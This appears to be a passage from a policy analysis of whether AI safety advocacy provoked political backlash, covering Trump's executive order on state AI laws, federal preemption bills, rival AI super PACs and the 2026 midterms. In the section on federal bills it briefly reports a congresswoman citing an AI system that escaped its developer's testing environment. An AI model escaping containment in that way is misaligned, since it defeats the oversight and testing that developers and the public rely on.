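Sacks could have been wrong about Anthropic and still have acted out of anger at it. The provocation claim depends on whether that anger led the White House to do something it would not otherwise have done. His post is weak evidence of this because he had reasons to write it even if anger did not change policy. One wealthy company is a more convenient opponent than fifty legislatures, many of which were passing popular laws on deepfakes and children's safety. Attacking Anthropic could also discourage other developers from endorsing state bills.

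Sacks had other quarrels with Anthropic too. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he had accused it of producing "woke AI". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticized the administration for letting companies sell advanced chips to China. Sacks said that Anthropic had cast itself as the administration's foe. Given these quarrels, he might well have attacked the company even if state laws had not bothered him.

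Amodei's reply should be treated the same way, since he was defending a company with federal contracts. Anyone can check his dates and his description of SB 53, but his account of the company's motives is no easier to confirm than Sacks's.

That October, Nolan quoted Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accusing safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. SB 1047's opponents had expressed the same fear in June 2024, before the administration existed and when the argument had no role in a fight over federal policy. That makes fear of California's influence a more credible motive than anger at one company. It doesn't show that the fear depended on safety advocates, because a strict California law from any source could have spread.

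An opponent's stated motive, such as a super PAC founder's, is more credible if the opponent gave it privately or early. It is also more credible if it weakened the opponent's own case, because people seldom say such things unless they are true.

Sacks's post was public, came three months after the moratorium failed, and carried little risk for him. An email to a colleague in the spring of 2025, in which he said he would leave the states alone if not for California's safety bills, would be much better evidence. An admission to investors that most state AI laws were harmless would be better still, because it would undercut his argument that the states were damaging startups.

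### The defense bill and the executive order

Five weeks after the post, the administration moved against state AI laws. On November 18, Trump wrote that "overregulation by the States" threatened AI investment, according to Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. He wanted Congress to put a federal standard in the National Defense Authorization Act or another bill, FedScoop reported. Members often try to attach unrelated measures to the defense act, which sets military policy each year, because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. Trump's open support was new, since he had made no direct public statement in favor of the summer's moratorium, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

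The next day Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described a draft order and reported that Sacks was involved in most of the work the draft assigned to agencies. On November 20 Republicans in Congress tried at the last minute to add preemption to the defense bill. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, wrote a few days later that the Republicans had not published the text and that the attempt seemed unlikely to succeed. The attempt failed. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) noted that members of both parties and some governors had criticized such measures, and that the White House had apparently paused its order in the meantime. Trump signed the order on December 11.

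A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to use lawsuits, grants and their own rules instead. The text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter "truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
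- States on that list lose access to some of the remaining BEAD broadband money, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require altered outputs.
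- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

Much of this predates SB 53's disclosure duties. Senator Cruz had tried to use broadband money against state AI laws in June 2025, and trade associations had complained of a patchwork since at least 2024. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, since Congress takes up the defense bill every year and Republicans had promised to try again after their defeat in July. The order would therefore probably have come in much the same form even if Anthropic had never endorsed a state bill. The best evidence that safety advocacy contributed is in the draft.

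### What changed between the draft and the signed order

*Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* (Macias, 2025) reports that the leaked draft was six pages long and marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft", a label for internal working documents. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* compares the draft with the signed order and describes a list of protected state laws in the draft, but the leaked text has no such list.

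| | Draft, November 2025 | Signed order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws named | California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act | Colorado's AI Act |
| People blamed | Backers of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | None |
| State bills counted | More than 1,000 | No figure |
| Disclosure laws | Commerce may list them; the FCC considers a national standard | The same |
| State laws the proposed federal bill must leave alone | None | Those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI |

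The drafters named California's SB 53 first, calling the risk of catastrophe "purely speculative", and then attacked Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Mintz's *Federal Preemption in AI Governance* (2025) also reported that the draft referred to both laws. If the drafters had named only SB 53, the draft would be strong evidence that frontier safety rules were the main grievance. Instead, it shows that the White House had at least two grievances, and safety groups had no part in the Colorado law.

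The draft also repeats Sacks's accusation in almost the same words, blaming the backers of that strategy for "inciting" the state laws. Sacks worked on the order, so the draft and his post probably reflect one person's view and should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that SB 53 and its backers made the White House push harder. The drafters might have named the law and blamed its backers 70 percent of the time if this were true, and still 35 percent of the time if it were false, because the accusation was already useful. The draft would then raise the observer's estimate to 57 percent. Counting the post as independent evidence of equal strength would raise it to 73 percent, which is too high.

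The draft is better evidence than the post in one respect, because officials had not yet released it. But they were writing it for the president to publish, so they had an audience in mind. It shows the arguments they were considering more reliably than their reasons for wanting the order.

Trump's signed order names only Colorado's law, but the White House had not necessarily stopped objecting to California's SB 53. The order kept the draft's instructions on disclosure, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The order also objects to states regulating beyond their borders, much as Krishnan did. The changes from the draft may have been political. Republican governors and senators had helped to defeat the moratorium, and an attack on "ideological bias" in Colorado was likely to please them more than an attack on a law meant to prevent mass-casualty disasters. The new exception for child safety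 also answered one of their objections. Emails among the drafters could confirm a political motive. A researcher who had only the signed order would have concluded that it had nothing to do with frontier safety.

The evidence suggests that safety advocacy gave the White House one of its targets and some of its language, but it probably had little effect on whether Trump acted.

### Federal bills in 2026

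By the time of the defense bill attempt, Bullock had concluded that a new moratorium would need federal rules attached. Outside the budget process, Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and few Democrats would agree to suspend state laws without getting something in return.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the moratorium the previous summer, released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She presented it as a way to put the December order into law and create "one federal rulebook", according to Biometric Update. House Democrats, by contrast, introduced a bill to protect the states' power to regulate AI. The White House published its own framework on March 20 and asked Congress to override state laws, Tech Jacks Solutions reported.

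On June 4 Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its main provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

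The draft, which its sponsors called the Great American AI Act, drew objections from nearly all sides. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the trade group NetChoice objected to the audits, two union presidents gave the bill "a hard no", and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked the audits but told Roll Call, in a story syndicated by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

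Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, thought the draft contained the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good as written because it would override too much state law. The sponsors defined development to include training, fine-tuning and the decision to release a model. Courts often consider what a law does in practice, so they could strike down a state law that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model, even if it is written to regulate chatbots already on sale. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of a Texas law against AI designed to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's rewritten AI law. He thought most safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only state laws on catastrophic risk.

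The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, described a uniform standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. According to FAI, the bill would override new state laws on those subjects but generally leave the states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. The safety advocates at ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

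Trahan revised the bill again. By December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it was one of three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. The others were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

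| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Suspends most laws aimed at AI for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Suspends laws on developing AI models for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides new laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosure | Much the same, with duties that depend on a developer's size |
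| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger laws in force | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger laws in force | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Leaves stronger laws in force | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models cause without their developers intending it |

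### Did the push against state laws help federal ones?

In eighteen months, the leading proposals changed from suspending state laws without any federal rules to setting federal rules that would leave stronger state laws in place. If the demand for preemption caused this change, the opposition that safety advocates supposedly provoked helped their cause.

Some evidence supports this. Republicans wanted preemption and offered federal safety rules as part of a deal to get it. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock, and the draft he released included audits and fines, which the 2025 moratorium had lacked. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, likewise argued that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Bullock also found that the sponsors had copied some of the draft's transparency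 rules almost word for word from a state law, SB 53.

The rival explanation is a change in the technology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trahan wrote that this had moved her to support the bill. Administration officials who had dismissed warnings about AI began to discuss licensing models before release, and the White House set up voluntary testing for hacking risks. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, from public use. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

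Preemption probably opened the negotiation, and the new models probably made the federal rules much stronger than they would otherwise have been. The idea of pairing preemption with federal rules is older than Mythos. Bullock was describing it in November 2025, and Trump asked for a national standard in December. But Trump wanted that standard to be "minimally burdensome", and audits, fines and a Democratic co-sponsor came only after April.

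The December proposals further weaken the case for preemption. If Congress would write federal rules only in exchange for preemption, dropping preemption should have ended the effort, yet members went on to propose stricter rules. The trade may still matter for passing a bill. Safety advocates have so far gained better drafts but no federal law, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

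The companies' requests have also changed. According to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI asked in September for mandatory federal rules and urged California to toughen a law the company had once fought, while its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, was still calling state-by-state lawmaking "reverse federalism". OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC that wanted Congress to override state laws, so these requests are weak evidence that the industry had accepted state regulation.

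The direct damage to state safety laws has been small. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois legislators passed theirs in May 2026 with mandatory outside audits, a requirement Wiener had left out of California's SB 53. The Justice Department did join a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, but no safety group had sponsored that law. Some legislators may have dropped bills for fear of a lawsuit or a lost grant, which a list of enacted laws would not show. Researchers could look for this harm by comparing the bills legislators drafted with those they introduced in states that depend heavily on federal broadband money.

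## The super PAC Leading the Future and the election of 2026

While Republicans in Washington were trying to override state AI laws, a group of technology investors and executives prepared to spend money supporting and opposing the politicians who write such laws. In late August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium, they announced the super PAC Leading the Future. Its backers included a16z; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna; the software company Perplexity; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and Ron Conway, the Newsom donor who had lobbied against SB 1047. They said they had more than $100 million. No other group has spent as much on elections to oppose strict AI laws, so if safety advocacy provoked it, the advocacy did serious harm to its own cause.

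### What it opposed and how it spent

Two political consultants run the organization. Josh Vlasto is a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt directed digital strategy for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support such policies. They described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and to create a patchwork of state rules. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

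The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In November 2025, its nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override stricter state laws.

| Date | Leading the Future's money |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million in initial funding, according to its founders |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised, according to the group; $39.3 million in the main committee's account on January 1 |
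| January to March 2026 | The main committee takes in $25.2 million and pays out $13.4 million, leaving $51.1 million |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million left after a gift of $10 million to each party's super PAC |
| After the November election | Just over $20 million left |

The account figures for January and March come from Leading the Future's (2026) report to the Federal Election Commission, and the June figure is from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The group's own total is much larger than the balance in its main account, probably because the total includes pledges and money held by affiliates. Its filings also show less than they should about where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges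 this broke disclosure rules.

By the end of June the network had spent more than $24 million on primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). It had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. The only candidate it had opposed was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, and it had spent about a third of its money against him.

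### Fairshake's contribution

Leading the Future looks like a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, because the two share people, donors and methods. Vlasto is also Fairshake's spokesman, and a16z was one of Fairshake's largest donors. In 2024 Fairshake and its allies spent about $135 million helping friendly candidates of both parties and attacking hostile ones, often in advertisements that never mentioned crypto. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* quotes a person familiar with its approach: "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Fairshake won nearly all its races that year, and Congress then began passing laws the industry wanted.

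Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes staff links beyond Vlasto. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and a former vice-president of the firm runs Build American AI. Build American AI's legal president is another former Targeted Victory executive, who had been treasurer of a group that paid for attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto. The article also reports that the nonprofit sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, much as a crypto group run by a Targeted Victory executive had graded politicians on crypto.

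Other companies copied Fairshake at about the same time. Meta started two super PACs, one for California and one for other states (Urwin, 2026, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, who studied Fairshake in 2024, had predicted that other industries would imitate it, and his group's 2026 analysis of such super PACs covers sports betting along with crypto and AI. Since sports betting companies don't face an AI safety movement, an industry with money and a regulatory problem had reason enough to build something like Leading the Future even without one.

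### What safety advocacy contributed

Statements from the launch seem to support the provocation claim. The "vast force" sounds like the safety movement, and *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (The Washington Post, 2025) reported that the founders wanted to "quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI could overpower humanity. Vlasto later said that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). But a super PAC's publicity is weak evidence of its motives.

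Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, has made the most explicit causal claim. He argued that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's growing part in AI legislation, and told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that without Anthropic's efforts "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". The dates only partly support this. Anthropic had already taken part in the fights over SB 1047 and the moratorium, but it endorsed SB 53 two weeks after the super PAC's launch, though the founders may have known that the endorsement was coming. Kovacevich's group had also opposed SB 1047 months before Anthropic supported it, which suggests that at least some of the industry opposed AI legislation without Anthropic provoking it.

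A better-supported cause is the failure of the moratorium. a16z and OpenAI had both supported it, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) linked the industry's election spending to its defeat. The defeat gave the donors an obvious reason to try to elect a friendlier Congress. Safety groups played only a modest part in it, so they explain little of this effect. The plan may also be older than the Senate vote. Transformer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chris Lehane, who ran much of the crypto company Coinbase's political work before joining OpenAI, took part in "initial conversations earlier in the year". A dated email from those conversations would show whether they began before the July 1 vote and which laws worried the participants.

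The influence of safety advocacy is clearest in the choice of Bores as a target. Vlasto and Moffatt attacked him for "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country, and CNBC reported that they opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed. Few state AI bills concerned frontier models, yet the network chose the sponsor of one as its first opponent. An industry group indifferent to safety laws would more likely have started with a sponsor of rules on hiring or chatbots.

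But the network did not attack everyone who supported safety laws. It did not oppose Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running in the same primary. By CNBC's count through June, it had not opposed Scott Wiener, who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat, either. Vlasto cited the network's support for the final RAISE Act as proof that it did not oppose all state laws. Kovacevich thought the network was trying to warn politicians against leading a push for regulation without the industry's input, which fits its choice of a single, prominent target.

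The super PAC therefore got its form, much of its staff and the belief that it would work from Fairshake. Donors wanted Leading the Future in 2025 because of commercial interest and the failed moratorium. Safety advocacy supplied the super PAC's best-known target and some of its language. Advocacy may also have increased the budget, but donors have published nothing that shows by how much.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

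OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 to several nonprofits that had criticized it also look like retaliation, but they have a strong rival explanation. The recipients included Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, and itbb's *The Influence Machine* mentions the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the change. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That plausibly explains questions to Encode about money, but it does little to explain why OpenAI would ask for Encode's communications on SB 53, as Calvin said the subpoena did, or why it included the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had taken no part in the case. The lawsuit probably gave OpenAI the opportunity and legal power to issue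 the subpoenas, while its dispute with the groups over regulation may have widened the requests. Neither motive connects the subpoenas to Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president but not the company.

### Did Leading the Future provoke its own opponents?

In late November 2025, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI* reproduced an announcement describing Public First as a counter to the industry's $100 million campaign.

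Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*, summarizing a *New York Times* report, gives the best evidence of why the founders of the network opposing Leading the Future acted. Safety activists, donors loosely connected to effective altruism and Anthropic employees had been "talking for a while" about how to counter the super PAC. They joked about calling their network "z16a", which is a16z with the letters swapped. Carson planned to raise about $50 million at first and eventually match the other side's $100 million. Presenting the effort as self-defence could help Carson raise money, but the organizers' joke is harder to explain as publicity, and their aim of matching the rival's budget suggests that Leading the Future affected how much they tried to raise.

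The order of events also fits. In September 2025, a few weeks after Leading the Future appeared, Jack Clark of Anthropic reportedly said that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy. Since that work was under way so soon, it may have begun before the group launched. The earlier talks that the *Times* described were about countering Leading the Future, so they don't show that anyone had planned a safety super PAC before it. If a donor memo from the spring of 2025 turned up proposing one, it would weaken the provocation claim considerably.

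Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12. Its stated reasons included the speed of AI progress, the lack of federal rules, and the complaint that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it cited the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and the need for stricter policy, and did not mention opposing money. Neither gift may be used to influence elections, so the reports that called them donations to a super PAC were wrong. The gifts can still help indirectly by paying for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

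Critics have suggested that Anthropic supports such policies because they would help its business, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. That motive existed before Leading the Future, so the super PAC probably didn't create the willingness to spend. But it seems to have hastened the decision, enlarged the budget and led the network to mirror its rival. On June 30, 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, and its organizers credited a growing backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Those ten days included the primary in which Bores lost.

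The new network is also less open about its donors, since Public First Action does not have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the safety side for relying on such a group to pay for election work. Without the donors' names, it is harder to check the organizers' explanation of where their money came from and why.

### The Bores race

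Bores was running in a crowded Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerrold Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Weigel wrote in November 2025 that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when Leading the Future targeted him. Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On June 23, 2026, Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores finished second, about 5,000 votes behind. Calvin argued that "the backlash from their push elevated Bores".

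| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| One week in late 2025 | $118,350 | None reported |
| By February 19, 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| By the primary | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million from Public First; $19 million counting other safety groups |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The later ones come from Rogelberg and from Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

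The attack gave Bores publicity. He used it in his campaign, and Weigel thought it had helped him. But by the end his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, and $15 million of friendly advertising could raise an obscure candidate without any backlash. If Public First spent that money because Leading the Future had attacked him, the attack did provoke a response, but more from donors than from angry voters. Some of his rise may also have been ordinary, because early polls in a crowded primary partly measure name recognition, and voters tend to settle on two or three candidates as election day approaches.

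Polls from different months could distinguish between these explanations. If Bores gained mostly in December and January, before Public First had spent anything on him, publicity from the attack would explain much of his rise. If he gained mostly after February, the advertising would be the more likely cause. Calvin has a stake in the publicity explanation because it implies that attacking safety advocates doesn't work.

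Leading the Future may also have helped to defeat Bores. If about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, the two would have tied, and $8 million of advertising against Bores could have changed that many votes. However, Lasher was expected to win and had the support of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, who contributed $10 million. Calvin noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result and took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. The group may simply have realized that celebrating would look bad.

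Neither network got what it wanted. Lasher supports a moratorium on building data centres as well as the RAISE Act, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his "cues" from either company. The Information's *Where Tech Political Spending Goes Next* called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because a race that should have been "sleepy" had become national news about AI. Carson called it a "tactical defeat" for Public First. The example did not frighten everyone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah Senate on the same day, after criticizing AI super PACs.

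The network's influence on the RAISE Act is uncertain. Transformer reported that Hochul was considering weakening the bill shortly after the first advertisements against Bores. She obtained smaller penalties and looser reporting rules before signing it. A $118,350 advertising campaign against one legislator seems unlikely to have moved a governor, and Hochul also faced pressure from others, including an a16z-backed group that reportedly planned to spend "north of six figures" against AI regulation in New York. The changes also brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which gave Hochul a compromise that another Democratic governor had already signed.

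### The November results, with crypto taken out

Crypto and AI groups together spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections, and headlines about their losses often combined the two. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of that. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by November 4, spending $74.7 million on those losses. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in a single race, the Ohio Senate election that Sherrod Brown won. Adding up the AI money in White's nine losses gives about $7 million, less than a tenth of the total.

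| Competitive race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
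| Alabama District 2 | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
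| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future lost both races in this table that it spent money on, and Public First won two of three. These numbers are too small to show that safety money was more effective, and party seems to explain the results better than AI policy does. A safety group's side won three races, and two of those were won by Democrats in a year when their party took control of Congress. Public First's candidate in Alabama lost even though the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. Stan, citing *Fortune*'s count of the closest races, reported that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost.

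Before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge and the observers he interviewed thought the industry had learned how much the public disliked AI and had retreated.

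Leading the Future may instead have favoured safe seats because it was copying Fairshake. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friends and produces an impressive success rate. In 2026 Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. But Fairshake was also willing to spend tens of millions of dollars in Ohio, while Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. The unspent money supports Sledge's view that its leaders had become cautious, although they may have been saving it for the next Congress.

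Each camp could claim success from the results. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's spokesman had told Axios in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and by that standard an ally in a safe seat counts as much as one who wins narrowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

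### Data centres and distrust of AI

Voters had other reasons to dislike the industry besides the super PACs. On election day they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed some Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres.

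The ballot measures are strong evidence that many communities oppose data centres, but they overstate opposition in the country as a whole because people usually put a question on the ballot where opposition already exists. They are weaker evidence about candidate races. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, lost three of its four competitive general election races, about as bad a record as the AI groups had, though crypto has little to do with AI data centres. A national swing to the Democrats could therefore have produced most of the AI groups' losses even if nobody had cared about data centres. To test whether AI money hurt a candidate, a researcher would have to compare Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who did not.

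Many Americans distrusted AI before most of the money arrived. A survey for the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025 found that only 17 percent of Americans wanted AI used more in everyday life. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Yet when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people which issues mattered to them, AI ranked 29th of 39, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Eth predicted in November 2025 that spending by both camps would make voters pay more attention to AI and so help whichever side voters agreed with. AI's rise in the ranking fits that prediction, but new data centres and powerful new models could also explain it.

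This distrust also limits how much can be blamed on, or credited to, safety advocates. Campaigns most often raised concerns about electricity bills, jobs and children's use of chatbots, and people can worry about all of these without having heard of a safety group. But when Claypool told Sledge why the public was hostile, one reason he gave was the claim that AI systems will "maybe kill us all". Both safety advocates and AI company executives have spread that warning, so advocacy may account for a small share of the distrust that Leading the Future met.

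## Counting backlash in net impact

An estimate of the net impact of AI safety advocacy should count only the difference that advocacy made to the effect of opposition to AI regulation. Some critics instead subtract everything that opponents have done since 2024 from what the advocates achieved, including opposition that would have existed without them.

Extra money that an industry spends because of a campaign is backlash, but it harms the public only if it changes an outcome. If the money buys advertisements that change no vote, the public loses nothing, but if it defeats a good law, the public loses the good that law would have done.

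### The formula

For a campaign that seeks one law and risks provoking one harmful reaction,

net impact = (P₁ − P₀) × V − (Q₁ − Q₀) × C

- P₁ is the chance that the law passes with the campaign, and P₀ is the chance that it passes without it.
- V is the good the law would do.
- Q₁ is the chance that the harmful reaction succeeds with the campaign, and Q₀ is the chance that it succeeds without it.
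- C is the harm the reaction would do.

V and C have to be in the same unit, such as lives saved, and cover the same years. Real campaigns face several possible reactions, and each needs its own term. Q₁ can also be lower than Q₀, which turns the second term into a gain. This would be true of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which safety groups helped to defeat, if they did more to stop it than to provoke it.

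Suppose a campaign raises the chance of passing a law worth 100 units from 10 percent to 40 percent, an expected gain of 30. It also raises the chance of a federal preemption law that would do 200 units of harm from 15 percent to 20 percent, an expected loss of 10. The campaign's net impact is +20. A critic who blames the campaign for the whole 20 percent chance of preemption would count a loss of 40 and get a net impact of −10.

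The critic's figure is what the formula gives if preemption had no chance at all without the campaign. The same campaign looks good or bad depending on that baseline:

| Chance of preemption without the campaign | Points the campaign added | Loss | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| 15% | 5 | 10 | +20 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 5% | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 0% | 20 | 40 | −10 |

In this example, the two sides only need to settle whether the baseline was above or below 5 percent. Advocates can make the opposite mistake by taking credit for the law's whole 40 percent chance, which would turn +20 into +30.

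Even if a campaign's net impact was positive, another campaign might have done better. Suppose the same advocates could have sought a milder law worth 40, raising its chance of passing from 10 percent to 80 percent while adding only one percentage point to the chance of preemption. They would have gained 28 and lost 2, for a net impact of +26. The argument that a disclosure bill would have done better than SB 1047 rests on this kind of comparison.

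### Judging after the event

Evaluators usually know the outcome, so they may be tempted to treat it as if it had been certain. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on whether campaigns have ever stopped a technology, found this error in its measure of success. The essay subtracted the chance that a restraint would have come about without protests from 100 percent. It should have subtracted that chance from the chance with protests, which may have been lower than 100 percent.

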